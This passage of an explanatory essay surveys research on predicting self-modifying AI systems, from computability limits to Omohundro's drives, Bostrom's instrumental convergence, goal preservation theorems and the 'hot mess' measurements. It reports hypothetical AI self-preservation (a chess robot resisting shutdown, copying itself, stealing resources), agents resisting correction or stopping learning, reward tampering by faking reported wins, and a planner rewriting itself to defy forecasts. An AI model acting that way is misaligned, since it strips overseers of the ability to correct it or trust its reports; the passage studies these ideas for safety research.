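Some of the summaries are of little use. Rule 110, which can carry out any computation, was the only one of the 256 rules that Israeli and Goldenfeld knew to be provably irreducible. One of its summaries tracks only the pattern 01010, which rule 110 never generates. A forecaster can predict with certainty that the pattern will be absent from every row after the first, but learns almost nothing else about those rows. Israeli and Goldenfeld also describe an automaton in which each cell holds a letter and a digit. The letters follow rule 110 and the digits follow rule 128, and neither affects the other. The automaton as a whole is irreducible, but the digits are easy to predict.

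A system can therefore make irreducible decisions and still have predictable high-level behaviour. An engineer could achieve something similar to the example of the letters and digits by surrounding a planner's complicated search with simple code that enforces a rule regardless of what the search returns. But Israeli and Goldenfeld accepted any summary that worked, whether or not anyone would want to know what it predicts. If the only predictable summary were about something other than late parcels, it would not help a customer worried about them. The automata also have no goals, so the finding gives no reason to expect a system's success or safety to be easy to forecast.

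### Forecasts that change the decision

A forecast that reaches the system can change the decision it describes. In *Man as a Mechanism*, MacKay (1960) imagined a scientist who knows exactly how a man's brain is working and writes a prediction for him to read. Reading a prediction about his breathing may excite the man and change how fast he breathes, but the scientist can allow for this. For example, if the man would take 8 + r/2 breaths a minute after reading a forecast of r, a forecast of 12 would make him take 14, but a forecast of 16 would come true.

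MacKay thought decisions were different. He argued that if a prediction describes the part of a man's brain that will take in the prediction, reading it must change that part, so no version can be accurate if he believes it. The scientist can have a correct prediction only by keeping it secret from him. MacKay called this logical indeterminacy. His argument works better for a complete description of the brain than for a forecast of a choice, since a man who reads that he will accept a job offer may believe the forecast and still accept.

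In *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior* (1965), the philosopher Michael Scriven imagined someone whose overriding aim is to prove forecasts wrong. She has at least two options, has all the predictor's information, and has time to work out what it implies before she chooses. If the information implied that she would choose A, she could work that out and would choose something else. The information must therefore imply either a false prediction or none, even if nobody tells her the forecast.

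Scriven accepted that vaguer predictions can still succeed against someone trying to falsify them. If she has 20 options, a forecaster can be fairly confident that she won't pick the twentieth. She also can't prove every predictor wrong, because 20 predictors could each name a different option. Scriven thought she could also falsify statistical forecasts. If the forecast is that she will choose from the first half of the options 70% of the time, she can do so 30% of the time. Reversing the percentages doesn't work against a forecast of 50%, so she would need another strategy, such as always choosing from the first half.

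In *Scriven on Human Unpredictability*, Lewis and Richardson replied that Scriven had unknowingly assumed that both people can finish their calculations. The predictor has to work out what the chooser will calculate, and the chooser has to work out what the predictor will calculate. Suppose that each needs at least one step more than the other performs. Then they can't both finish, however many steps each has available. If the predictor has 2,000 steps and the chooser has 1,000, the predictor finishes and the chooser never learns the forecast, so it can be right. If the numbers are reversed, the predictor has to guess.

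Each predictor may therefore fail against some chooser even though no chooser escapes every predictor. Scriven needed a chooser who would escape them all. Lewis and Richardson also considered a chooser who can calculate for as long as she likes. She would have to be capable of endless calculation, which they did not accept as possible even in principle.

Their objection does not help a predictor who shows the forecast to the system. A device that outputs 1 when it reads 0, and 0 when it reads 1, needs almost no calculation. *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences* points out that determinism doesn't rule out such a device. Any forecast the device reads will be wrong, but an onlooker who doesn't reveal a prediction to it can predict both the forecast and the response. Syrakos (2024), in *Free Will and the Paradox of Predictability*, concludes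 that the paradox shows only the obvious fact that nobody can make a prediction while also acting to disprove it. A developer can avoid the problem by ensuring that the system can't read the forecasts or work them out.

### Predicting one's own decisions

A system that forecasts its own decisions has access to those forecasts. In *A Turing test for free will* (2013), the physicist Seth Lloyd uses the theory of computation to study how far such self-prediction can go. He treats a decider as a program that answers yes or no to a question, or never answers. No method can foresee every decider's answer to every question, including whether an answer will ever come, because such a method would solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

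Lloyd adds an argument about deciders with a time limit, where failing to answer in time counts as a no. Suppose that each of these deciders has a number and that a program F could predict any of them within the same limit. We could then build a decider G that, when given the number k, uses F to predict how decider k will answer question k and gives the opposite answer. G needs only slightly more time than F, so it is also one of the time-limited deciders and has its own number. When G receives that number, it gives the opposite of the answer F predicts for it. F therefore cannot exist, and any general method of prediction must sometimes take longer than the decision itself.

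Lloyd cites a result by Hartmanis and Stearns that computing the contrary answers takes at most about the square of the time limit. For a limit of a million steps, that is on the order of 10¹² steps, which the computer in the earlier example would complete in 17 minutes.

Lloyd sometimes claims more than he proves. He writes that anyone who wants to know a decision must put in at least as much effort as the decider did. But he proves only that a method that works for all deciders must sometimes be slower than the decider. Elsewhere in the paper, he notes that some decisions must be unpredictable, but not all. He recalls studying the menu for a long time at a restaurant in Santa Fe, where his wife always knew, without simulating his deliberation, that he would order the half plate of chile rellenos. A planner with records of its past routes could likewise predict many of its turns without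 repeating the search.

### What changes when a system modifies itself

Self-modification does not change the general impossibility results. Rice's theorem already covers self-modifying programs, because one can treat a program and every version it might turn itself into as one larger program. Computational irreducibility and Lloyd's argument apply in full to programs that never change.

The ways around these results are less reliable when a system can modify itself. A proof that a planner never uses a closed road may no longer apply once the planner rewrites its code, unless the proof covers every rewrite it can make or the planner has to prove the rule again before each change. A time limit guarantees an answer only while the system cannot remove the limit. A predictor's copy of the system becomes outdated unless it undergoes the same changes, which may require giving it the same experiences.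 A summary like the one for rule 146 may fail when the rule changes.

A rewrite can increase or decrease the number of steps the program takes to reach a decision. If every rewrite doubled that number, ten rewrites would multiply it by 1,024. A decision that once took 10¹² steps would then take about 10¹⁵, and the same computer would need 12 days to run it instead of 17 minutes. A rewrite that removed wasted steps would make the planner faster to simulate.

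Yampolskiy's limit, like Vinge's principle, restricts prediction further only if the system becomes more capable than its predictor. Scriven's paradox arises only if the system can find out the forecasts and has a reason to defy them, and it could gain both by rewriting itself. Suppose the planner gained access to the screen where the dispatcher posts forecasts, and changed its goal to surprising the dispatcher. It could then make every posted forecast of a turn wrong. The planner would still have to obey the laws of physics, and it couldn't use closed roads if the program that deletes them from its map ran on a computer it couldn't access.

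## The view that capable systems become more predictable

The planner that made every posted forecast wrong had to change its goal first. Stephen Omohundro, a computer scientist at the company Self-Aware Systems, argued that capable systems would almost always avoid such a change. In *The Nature of Self-Improving Artificial Intelligence* (2007), he asked whether a system's behaviour would still be predictable after many generations of self-improvement. He answered that self-improving systems converge on a single architecture, which comes from John von Neumann's work on the foundations of microeconomics. If he is right, a system's later versions may be more predictable than its first.

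### Why self-improvement might make a system consistent

An agent with this architecture has a utility function, which gives each possible outcome a number for how desirable it is. The agent picks the action with the highest expected utility:

EU(a) = Σ P(o | a) × U(o)

Here P(o | a) is the probability the agent gives to outcome o if it takes action a, and U(o) is the utility of that outcome.

Omohundro's *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a March 2008 talk, describes what can go wrong for an agent with inconsistent preferences. Suppose a traveller prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. If she will pay $10 for each move to a city she likes better, she can go from Memphis to Chicago, then to New York, then back to Memphis, and be $30 poorer. Competitors can profit from inconsistencies like this, so markets and evolution tend to remove the ones that somebody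 is exploiting. A system that can inspect and rewrite itself could also look for inconsistencies that nobody is exploiting, and would have a reason to fix them unless doing so took too many resources.

A consistent agent is easier to predict because some of its choices follow from others. Ten options form 45 pairs, and there are 2⁴⁵, or about 35 trillion, ways to choose one option from every pair. Only about 3.6 million of these follow a single ranking from best to worst. A forecaster who knows that an agent has such a ranking, and sees its nine choices between neighbours in the ranking, can work out the other 36.

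Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, doubts that agents have a general reason to become fully consistent. An agent that never expects to meet a bookmaker clever enough to exploit its inconsistent beliefs, or that refuses all bets, loses little by keeping some of them and saves the effort of correcting them. Agents could therefore stop well short of full consistency.

Consistency alone also rules out very little behaviour. The traveller may enjoy flying, in which case she got what she paid for. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, point out that any behaviour is optimal for some utility function, namely one that assigns the highest utility whenever the agent's latest action matches that behaviour. To predict what an agent will do, a forecaster needs to know what its goal is about, such as parcels or chess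 games.

### Bostrom's three routes to prediction

Bostrom had argued since the late 1990s that people could know something about the goals of a superintelligence. Vinge had called the world after superhuman intelligence unknowable. In a reply reprinted in *A critical discussion of Vinge's singularity concept* (Brin, Broderick and colleagues, 2013), Bostrom objected that this claim goes much further than admitting ignorance. Anyone who believed it would have no reason to try to make the change to superhuman intelligence go well, because they could not anticipate the effects of their present actions. He suggested that the future might instead follow one of a small number of tracks, depending on the values that people gave the first superintelligence. Someone who knew those values might still be unable to calculate which arrangement of matter would best satisfy them.

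*The Superintelligent Will* starts from the orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. Knowing that a system is intelligent is therefore almost no help in working out its final goal. Bostrom describes three ways to make predictions anyway.

A forecaster can predict a system's behavior from its design or from the motives it inherits. If the designers can give a system a stable goal, someone who knows that goal can predict that the system will pursue it, even before the designers build it. A detailed digital copy of a person's brain might keep that person's motives, although copying errors or later enhancements could corrupt them.

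Bostrom's third route is through convergent instrumental reasons, which are reasons for agents with a wide range of final goals to pursue the same intermediate aims. He expects many intelligent agents to try to keep operating, keep their final goals, become more intelligent, improve their technology and acquire resources. Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, had called similar tendencies "drives", meaning that they will be present unless something explicitly counteracts them.

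Suppose a forecaster thinks a system is equally likely to have any one of ten goals, and that more computing power would help it achieve nine of them. A guess at the goal has a 10% chance of being right. If the system has a 50% chance of noticing when computing power would help, and seeks it whenever it notices, the forecaster should expect it to seek computing power with probability 45%. If the system is certain to notice, the probability is 90%. This is why Bostrom thinks his third route becomes more useful as agents become more intelligent.

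Even an agent with a modest goal might seek resources without limit. Bostrom imagines one that only has to make 32 paperclips. After making them, it could use more resources to keep checking the count, as long as it had no better use for them. But this reasoning does not apply to every agent. A planner that cared only about today's parcels would have no reason to protect itself tomorrow, and an agent without the technology to get extra resources easily may find that they aren't worth the effort.

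A predictable system may also be predictably dangerous. In his talk, Omohundro argued that even a robot built to play chess would resist being turned off, copy itself onto other machines and steal resources, unless its designers were very careful.

### Why an agent would keep its goal

Design and inheritance help with long-term forecasts only if the goal survives each modification. The argument that it usually will runs as follows:

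1. Before modifying itself, an agent predicts what its successor would do.
2. It judges the results by its present goal, because that is the goal it has when it makes the decision.
3. A successor with a different goal will usually do less for the present goal than an equally capable successor that shares it.
4. The agent therefore prefers a successor that shares its goal.

Suppose the courier company's planner, which gets 97% of parcels delivered on time, considers a rewrite that would change its goal to saving fuel. The rewrite would cut fuel use by a fifth but lower on-time deliveries to 80%. The new planner would rate this as a success, but the old planner makes the decision, and its goal doesn't include fuel, so it would reject the rewrite. If the rewrite also included a much faster search that raised on-time deliveries to 98%, the old planner would accept it, unless it could take the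 faster search without the new goal.

Self-Aware Systems' *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) calls the utility function the most precious part of a system. In its example, a chess robot resists a change that would make it also play checkers, because it would then play less chess.

Omohundro and Bostrom both discuss exceptions. An agent might discard part of its goal if storing that part took more resources than it was likely to be worth. It might adopt a visible desire for revenge to deter attacks. It might also have a goal about its own goals, such as becoming compassionate. Bostrom adds that an agent may change its goals because others have preferences about them. Omohundro considered his exceptions odd cases, but deterrence could matter a good deal where several powerful systems compete.

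An agent that tries to keep its goal may still lose it by mistake. If each rewrite independently had a 99% chance of preserving the goal, the chance of the goal surviving 100 rewrites would be about 37%. At 99.9% per rewrite, the chance would be about 90%.

### The formal conditions

Everitt and colleagues formalized the argument and found that it depends on how an agent evaluates its future. In their model, an agent can change itself at every step by replacing either its utility function or its policy, the rule it uses to choose actions.

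In one example, an agent plays chess by typing moves into a text interface. Because of a bug, it can also type a command that replaces its utility function with one that always gives the maximum score. Suppose the agent has ten games left and scores one point for each win. It would win seven with its present goal, but only one if it stopped caring about chess.

| Agent | How it evaluates the future | Value of keeping its goal | Value of changing it | What it does |
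|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | By whatever goal it will have at the time | 7 | 10 | Changes its goal |
| Ignorant | By its present goal, assuming it will go on choosing as it does now | 7 | 7 | Either |
| Realistic | By its present goal, allowing for how its successor would choose | 7 | 1 | Keeps its goal |

Everitt and colleagues proved a general result for each type of agent. A hedonistic agent gets the highest possible value by making every outcome count as perfect. An ignorant agent is indifferent to modifying itself, so it may damage itself by accident. A realistic agent that starts with an optimal policy will adopt only policies whose actions are just as good by its original goal. An agent therefore preserves its goal only if it anticipates the effects of a modification and judges them by its present goal.

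Hibbard had already shown in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) that a similar agent would not choose to change its utility function, but he assumed that it would modify itself only for a strict improvement. Everitt and colleagues dropped this assumption, so their result also covers agents that choose arbitrarily between equally good options. It therefore guarantees the value of a successor's decisions without determining which ones it makes. A successor could play a different move from its predecessor in every position, as long as the two moves were equally good.

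The theorem has demanding conditions. The agent must choose optimally from the start and know which of its actions will modify it and how. Its beliefs about the environment must not depend on its modifications. Existing AI systems don't choose optimally in complicated settings, so the theorem describes an ideal that capable systems might approach. The theorem also covers only situations that the agent's own choices lead to, so the agent's policy for other situations could be terrible.

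A system that preserves its goal may still cheat. The theorem does not rule out the chess agent reprogramming the interface to report false wins. Omohundro gives a similar warning about a robot whose goal is to increase the number in its register of games won. The robot could change the number directly, so a forecaster who expects it to play good chess has misread its goal.

Goal preservation would also make designers' mistakes last longer. Everitt and colleagues note that a realistic agent with a badly specified goal will resist correction. If the designers meant the goal to change as the agent learned more, the agent may modify itself to stop learning.

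### When specific decisions become easier to predict

So far the argument concerns goals and outcomes, but capability can make individual decisions more predictable too. In the three-move game, where the predictor gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 of winning, a player who failed to find the winning move always played A. Suppose that such a player picks one of the three moves at random instead. If c is again the probability of finding the winning move:

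P(guess is right) = 0.6c + (1 − c)/3 = 1/3 + 0.267c

P(player wins) = c + (1 − c)/3 = 1/3 + 0.667c

| Capability c | First guess is right | Player wins | Entropy of the move | Entropy of the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 33% | 1.58 bits | 0.92 bits |
| 0.5 | 47% | 67% | 1.52 bits | 0.92 bits |
| 1 | 60% | 100% | 1.30 bits | 0 bits |

The predictor's best guess is still A, and that guess is now right more often as the player improves. But the result becomes harder to predict before it becomes easier. Its entropy rises to 1 bit at c = 0.25, when the player wins half the time, and then falls.

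At c = 1 the two versions of the game are identical, because an expert never has to fall back on habit or chance. They differ in how well the predictor knows the weak player. Let g be the predictor's chance of naming the winning move, which is 0.6 here, and q its chance of guessing what the player will do after failing to find that move. Then:

P(guess is right) = q + (g − q)c

As the player becomes more capable, the predictor's accuracy rises if g is greater than q and falls if g is smaller. Accuracy therefore falls when the player always falls back on A, which makes q = 1, but rises when it falls back on a random move, which makes q = 1/3. If the player fell back on A 40% of the time and on a random move otherwise, q would be 0.4 + 0.6/3 = 0.6, equal to g, and the player's capability would not affect the predictor's accuracy.

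This helps explain how both views can be right about different predictors of the same system. The courier company's dispatcher has learned the old planner's bad habits, so q is high and an upgrade makes the planner harder for the dispatcher to predict. A driver who knows the city well but has never seen the planner at work may find the upgraded version easier to predict, because it more often chooses the street the driver would choose.

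A predictor's knowledge of good decisions also matters more as the system improves. If the predictor in the random-error game learned to name the winning move 90% of the time, its accuracy would rise from 60% to 90% against an expert but stay at 33% against a player with c = 0.

### The limit set by ties

Even a predictor who can judge the quality of every action perfectly may be unable to guess which one a system will choose. If n actions are equally good and the system picks among them at random, the predictor will be right only 1 time in n. The chance of predicting a whole sequence of such decisions is smaller still. If a van's route includes ten junctions, each with two equally good exits, the chance of guessing the whole route is 1 in 1,024, even if the van is certain to arrive on time.

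Greater capability can break ties between options or create them. If an old planner rated two streets the same, a better one may detect that one is three seconds faster. But a perfect chess player that cares only about winning has no reason to prefer one winning move to another. If five legal moves preserve the win, even a perfect judge of chess may have only a 1 in 5 chance of guessing its move. A weaker player that always looked for a simple way to win might be easier to predict.

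This limit disappears if the predictor knows how the system breaks ties. If a planner breaks ties by taking the street whose name comes first in the alphabet, anyone who knows this rule can fully predict its choices. But such a rule is not part of the goal, so a successor could change it without doing any worse by its predecessor's standards.

### Whether behaviour reveals the goal

Goal preservation is little help to a forecaster who does not know the goal. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) examines whether an observer could infer an agent's goal from its behaviour alone. The paper assumes that the observer already knows what the agent will do in every situation. The observer must then separate this behaviour into a reward function, which represents the goal, and a planner, which turns the goal into actions and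 includes all the agent's skills and biases.

The same behaviour can come from very different combinations of goals and planning ability. A chess player who loses every game may want to win but play badly, or may want to lose and be good at it. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that any behaviour is compatible with any reward function, because a planner could produce that behaviour whatever the reward function.

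Choosing the simplest explanation does not necessarily rule out such strange planners. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the explanation, and found that some of the strange explanations are among the simplest. In one, the agent has no goal and just behaves as it does. In another, its goal is to do exactly what it does. An explanation that people would find reasonable also has an opposite of about the same length, which reverses the goal and adds a planner that always works against that reversed goal, so both explanations predict the same behavior.

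These explanations predict the same behaviour until the system changes. Suppose a rewrite corrects the route planner's reasoning but leaves its goal unchanged. More parcels will arrive on time if its goal was on-time delivery, but the same correction would make parcels late if its goal was late delivery and its faulty reasoning had been systematically defeating that goal. The planner's delivery record before the rewrite could be identical in both cases.

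Nobody would take the second explanation seriously for a real route planner, because engineers know why they built it. Armstrong and Mindermann think people judge each other's goals using shared "normative assumptions" about which goals are likely and what behaviour is roughly rational. Their result shows that identifying a goal requires some such assumption, not that it is impossible. Omohundro's argument could provide part of that assumption, since a system that had become nearly rational would not keep defeating its own goal. But an observer would need evidence other than behaviour to know that the system was nearly rational.

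Methods that infer an agent's goals often assume that its errors are random and that it chooses better actions more often than worse ones. If the agent keeps making the same mistake, such a method can misclassify it as a preference. A weak player's goal is therefore easier to infer when its errors are random than when they are habitual, even though random errors make its moves in the three-move game hard to predict.

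Knowing the goal may not be enough either. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) considered agents that choose the best action according to their own model of the world. They assumed that an observer can see an agent's decisions and results, and that the agent correctly predicts the effects of its actions in its training environment.

In an example from Bellot and colleagues, a medical AI chooses between two treatments for a disease that also depends on blood pressure. Doctors then want to use it for patients who take a second drug that holds their blood pressure at a fixed level. Bellot and colleagues built two models of the disease that fit all the earlier observations exactly. Under one, the first treatment works for 20% of the new patients and the second for 80%. Under the other, the first works for 80% and the second for 40%. An observer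 who doesn't know which model the AI has learned cannot tell which treatment it will choose, even knowing that its goal is the best result for patients.

Observers can predict an AI's choices better when the new situation was already common in its training environment. Bellot and colleagues give a condition under which an observer can prove that the AI will not choose a certain action, and a stricter one under which only one action remains possible. Both results depend on the AI's competence. If it might choose an action it believed was worse, the observer could not rule out any action by this method.

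### From broad aims to particular acts

Forecasts based on instrumental convergence don't require knowing a system's final goal, but they are less specific. An article from the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies concludes that convergence makes superintelligent systems "slightly more predictable" to people. Bostrom himself warns that an agent with convergent aims may not be easy to predict, because it could pursue them in ways people would not think of, perhaps using undiscovered physics.

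The forecaster who gave a 90% probability that a system would seek more computing power might see four equally likely ways for it to do so: buying it, renting it, stealing it or writing more efficient code. Each would then have a probability of 22.5%. If the system might also find a method not on the list, those figures would be too high, but the forecast that it would seek computing power could still be right. For a company that owns computers, whether a system rents or steals them matters more than the aim behind both.

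## The view that more capable systems may act less consistently

Any forecast based on a system's aims assumes that the system will keep pursuing them. Sohl-Dickstein (2023), then a researcher at Google Brain, questioned that assumption in the essay *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment*. He proposed that the more intelligent an agent is, the less coherently it tends to behave. By contrast, many warnings about superintelligence assume that it would be "supercoherent", meaning that it would pursue a goal more consistently than any person or institution does.

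His main example is people, who seem to be the most intelligent animals but have inconsistent, changing goals and often sabotage themselves. He also observes that when a language model does something unexpected, it is almost never pursuing a clear goal of its own. Its behaviour tends to depend on small details, such as the wording of the prompt. Acting only in pursuit of one goal is a strong constraint, and he expects it to become harder to satisfy as a system grows more complex.

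The theory matters for prediction because, under Vingean uncertainty, we are unsure what an agent will do but confident about where its actions will lead. In Yudkowsky's example, the passenger expected to reach the airport because the friend driving him kept heading there. Suppose the route has 20 junctions and the friend has a 5% chance of taking a wrong turn at each. If he never corrects a wrong turn, they arrive 36% of the time. If he corrects nine in ten wrong turns, they arrive 90% of the time, although the passenger still can't predict the route. Neither forecast would be useful if the friend kept changing his mind about the destination.

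### A survey of opinions

Sohl-Dickstein tested his theory by surveying 14 scientists he knew. Four of them listed a total of 60 machine-learning models, non-human organisms, well-known people and human institutions. Five people then ranked these entities by intelligence, and six others ranked them by coherence. None of them knew the hypothesis, and each list started in random order. Among living creatures, organisations and machine-learning models alike, the entities ranked as more intelligent were also ranked as less coherent.

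This is evidence about the opinions of 11 people with similar backgrounds, and Sohl-Dickstein called the experiment a pilot. The raters broadly agreed about intelligence, but their rankings of coherence differed widely, perhaps because they understood the question differently.

He also pointed out that people may judge behavior incoherent when they don't understand the plan behind it. Crows may be as coherent as sea anemones, but people understand fewer of a crow's actions. If more capable agents are harder to follow, as Vinge's principle suggests, raters would rank them as less coherent even if they pursued their goals perfectly.

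An agent can also become more effective while becoming less coherent. Sohl-Dickstein suggested that effectiveness is roughly an agent's total capability multiplied by the share of it used coherently. If capability triples while that share falls from 80% to 40%, effectiveness rises by half. *Notes on the hot mess theory of AI misalignment*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, argues that a system's influence on its environment matters more for safety than its coherence. A forecaster would still need to know about coherence, because influence alone does not determine what a system will bring about.

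### Errors that repeat and errors that vary

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, replaced opinions with measurements of AI models. Sohl-Dickstein was one of the researchers. They gave a model the same task many times and divided its error into two parts:

Error = Bias² + Variance

Bias measures how far the model's average result is from the correct one. Variance measures how much individual attempts differ from that average. Incoherence, which the paper calls error-incoherence, is the share of the total error that comes from variance:

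Incoherence = total variance / total error

It ranges from 0, when the model makes the same errors every time, to 1, when none of its error is systematic.

For coding tasks, Hägele and colleagues gave each attempt a 1 for every automated test that its code passed and a 0 for every test that it failed. If a model passes a test with probability p, its error on that test is 1 − p, its squared bias is (1 − p)² and its variance is p(1 − p). Three imaginary coding agents, each facing the same ten tests, illustrate the measure:

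| Agent | Error | Bias² | Variance | Incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always passes the same six tests and fails the other four | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0 | 0 |
| Passes each test in 60% of attempts | 0.40 | 0.16 | 0.24 | 0.60 |
| Passes each test in 95% of attempts | 0.05 | 0.0025 | 0.0475 | 0.95 |

In this example, incoherence is the chance that a new attempt will pass a test that an earlier attempt failed. The third agent has the highest incoherence, but its results are much easier to predict than the second agent's. A forecaster who knew every pass rate would have an expected Brier score of 0.24 for the second agent and about 0.05 for the third, equal to the agents' variances. A forecaster therefore needs to know the variance itself, not just its share of the error, to judge how predictable a system's results are.

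### What the experiments found

Hägele and colleagues tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the open Qwen3 family, all 2025 models that write out their reasoning before answering. The tasks included graduate-level science questions (GPQA), general-knowledge questions (MMLU), 500 software problems from SWE-bench, and questions about how a model would behave in situations relevant to AI safety. The models attempted each question or problem at least 30 times.

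| What changed | What happened to incoherence |
|---|---|
| Longer reasoning or more actions | Rose on all types of task |
| Larger model, easy questions | Fell |
| Larger model, hardest questions | Mixed: mostly flat or rising, with noisy results |
| Larger model, artificial optimisation task | Rose |
| Larger reasoning budget | Fell slightly, except for Sonnet 4 |
| Averaging several answers | Fell |

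The finding about length is the most consistent, although the paper shows only the question sets with noticeable trends for the multiple-choice safety questions. Models tend to reason for longer on harder questions, so difficulty could explain the result. To check this, Hägele and colleagues split the attempts at each question into a shorter half and a longer half. The longer attempts were about as accurate as the shorter ones, but a substantially larger share of their error came from variance.

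*Another short critique of the Anthropic “Hot Mess” paper* suggests instead that a long chain of reasoning may be able to justify more of the possible answers than a short one, whichever model writes it. The “Hot Mess” result would then be due more to the questions than to the models. A forecaster could still treat long reasoning as a sign that the answer is likely to vary, without knowing the cause.

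Hägele and colleagues compared Qwen3 models of different sizes, with up to 32 billion parameters, or learned weights. Larger models made fewer errors at every level of difficulty and improved fastest on the hardest questions. On those questions, bias fell faster than variance, so variance made up a larger share of the remaining error. Two older types of model, Gemma3 and Llama3, showed broadly similar patterns, but Llama3's incoherence did not rise on the hardest MMLU questions. Reasoning length predicted incoherence better than model size did. On GPQA, Qwen3 models of every size had nearly the same incoherence at a given reasoning length, even though the larger ones scored better.

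The artificial task used much smaller networks, with between 47,000 and 5 million parameters. Hägele and colleagues trained them to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function. Larger networks ended up closer to that point, and their bias fell much faster than their variance. But each network always chose its most likely next output, so it would follow the same path whenever it started from the same place. The variance came from using 4,096 different starting points, not from randomness in the networks' outputs, and a predictor with a copy of the network could have predicted every result.

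Hägele and colleagues collected 320 answers from o4-mini to each GPQA question and found that averaging answers made the results more consistent, with variance falling in inverse proportion to the number of answers averaged. An average of 32 answers would have about 3% of the variance of a single answer, with the same bias. An agent acting in the world often can't use this method because it can't undo an action and try again.

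### The dispute over what incoherence means

In *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* (2026), LessWrong user RobertM objected that the paper's definition of incoherence has little to do with the word's ordinary meaning. By this measure, a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 would be extremely incoherent even though it would hardly ever make a mistake, while a broken model that gives the same answer to every question would be perfectly coherent. RobertM also argued that bias caused by lack of ability differs from bias caused by pursuing another goal. A model that keeps choosing the same wrong answer to a chemistry question probably doesn't know the right one.

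He thought the results on model size were mixed at best. As the Gemma3 models grew larger, their incoherence fell on four of the five groups of questions and rose slightly on the hardest group. One of the researchers replied that two of the paper's three main comparisons showed a clear rise in incoherence with intelligence. But those two were the opinion survey and the artificial task, which provide little evidence about large AI models. The evidence better supports the researcher's more cautious conclusion that greater intelligence does not consistently reduce incoherence.

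Another of the researchers conceded that "cross-sample error-consistency" would be a more precise name for what they measured, and that some of the writing had overstated what the results imply about superintelligence. The team later revised its blog post about the paper.

They still disagreed about why a capable system would become consistent. Hägele and colleagues argued that almost none of the possible dynamical systems, meaning systems whose state changes over time according to a rule, optimise a fixed goal. RobertM answered that almost none of them write grammatical English either, and that AI companies train models specifically to complete long tasks. One of the researchers replied that this training reduces a model's total error but puts little direct pressure on how the remaining error divides into bias and variance.

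A commenter on RobertM's post also raised a problem with the 2023 survey, which asked raters both whether an entity seemed to pursue a single fixed goal and whether it avoided undermining itself. An agent that skilfully pursued many complicated goals could do badly on the first question but well on the second. A forecaster might find such an agent hard to understand at first but reliable once its goals were known.

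### Evidence that preferences become more consistent

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tested consistency in the sense used by the rationality argument, which is whether an agent's choices fit a utility function. They compiled 500 outcomes, such as receiving a kayak or a 10% fall in global poverty, and asked 23 language models to choose between pairs of them by answering only "A" or "B". They usually asked each question ten times and presented each pair in both orders. They then fitted a formula to the answers:

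P(x preferred to y) = Φ((μx − μy) / √(σx² + σy²))

Here μ is the average utility of an outcome to the model, σ² is the variance of that utility between answers, and Φ converts the result into a probability using the normal distribution. If x has an average utility of 1, y has 0 and both variances are 0.5, the model should prefer x 84% of the time. If one set of utilities accurately predicts choices that were not used to fit the formula, the model's preferences are consistent.

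The formula predicted the choices of larger models more accurately. Larger models were also less likely to have circular preferences like those that cost Omohundro's traveller $30. Random answers would produce a cycle among three outcomes 25% of the time, but the largest models produced one less than 1% of the time. Larger models also had more similar preferences, so knowing what one preferred could help a forecaster predict the choices of another.

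Mazeika and colleagues also asked open-ended questions, such as which painting a model would save from a museum fire. The largest models chose their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time. This suggests that the utilities help predict a model's answers, but a forecaster relying on them would still often be wrong.

The method also hides some inconsistency. Some models always chose "A" when they had no clear preference, even after the two outcomes swapped places. Mazeika and colleagues treated this as an expression of indifference, and averaging over both orders made the formula fit better. But the average leaves out the order of the options, which a forecaster would need to predict the model's next answer.

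Preferences that are consistent at one moment may also change predictably over time. Mazeika and colleagues found that the larger the model, the more closely its choices between money now and money later fitted hyperbolic discounting, in which the value of a reward falls steeply at first and then more slowly. Suppose a model divides the value of a reward by 1 + 0.1t, where t is the delay in months. It would prefer $1,050 in 13 months to $1,000 in 12 months, but a year later it would prefer $1,000 immediately to $1,050 in a month. Mazeika and colleagues did not test whether models reverse their choices in this way.

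The two papers do not necessarily contradict each other. A system can have consistent preferences and still act inconsistently, just as a chess player can want to win every game and lose each one through a different mistake. Mazeika and colleagues measured preferences through one-letter answers, while Hägele and colleagues found the most incoherence on tasks that required long reasoning or many actions. The evidence conflicts more directly on questions about a model's own future. When asked about being disconnected, Sonnet 4 switched between two answers in almost every attempt, although Hägele and colleagues chose this example for its high variance.

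### What each side expects from self-improvement

If the hot mess theory is right, a system that makes itself more intelligent may also pursue its goals less consistently. But Sohl-Dickstein acknowledged that a sufficiently intelligent system might examine its own behaviour and make itself more coherent, as Omohundro expected. Sohl-Dickstein suggested watching for signs that intelligence and coherence have started to rise together, because he would take that as a warning that a system might consistently pursue the wrong goal.

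Hägele and colleagues expect that when capable AI systems fail at long, difficult tasks, the failures will look more like industrial accidents than the pursuit of a hidden goal. Redesigning an AI system is such a task, so if their finding extends to it, two identical copies could make different mistakes while rewriting themselves and produce different successors. They make an exception for systems trained towards a badly specified goal. As such a system becomes more capable, its other errors may shrink until most of those that remain come from consistently pursuing that goal.

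The preference results suggest a tendency towards goal preservation. Mazeika and colleagues described to models futures in which their preferences had reversed, and found that larger models were more averse to reversals of their strongest preferences. They cautioned that this does not show that current models resist being changed. They also changed one model's preferences by training it on a simulated citizens' assembly's answers to about 10,000 questions. Its agreement with the assembly on new questions rose from 73.2% to 90.6%, so consistent preferences can still be easy for a developer to alter.

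Neither paper tests these inferences about self-improvement, because none of the models studied modified itself. The size comparisons used separately trained models. A Qwen3 model with 32 billion parameters, for example, is not a later version of a smaller one. A direct test would give each version of a self-modifying system the same tasks repeatedly and measure bias and variance separately.

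## Whether a successor can be trusted without foreseeing its decisions

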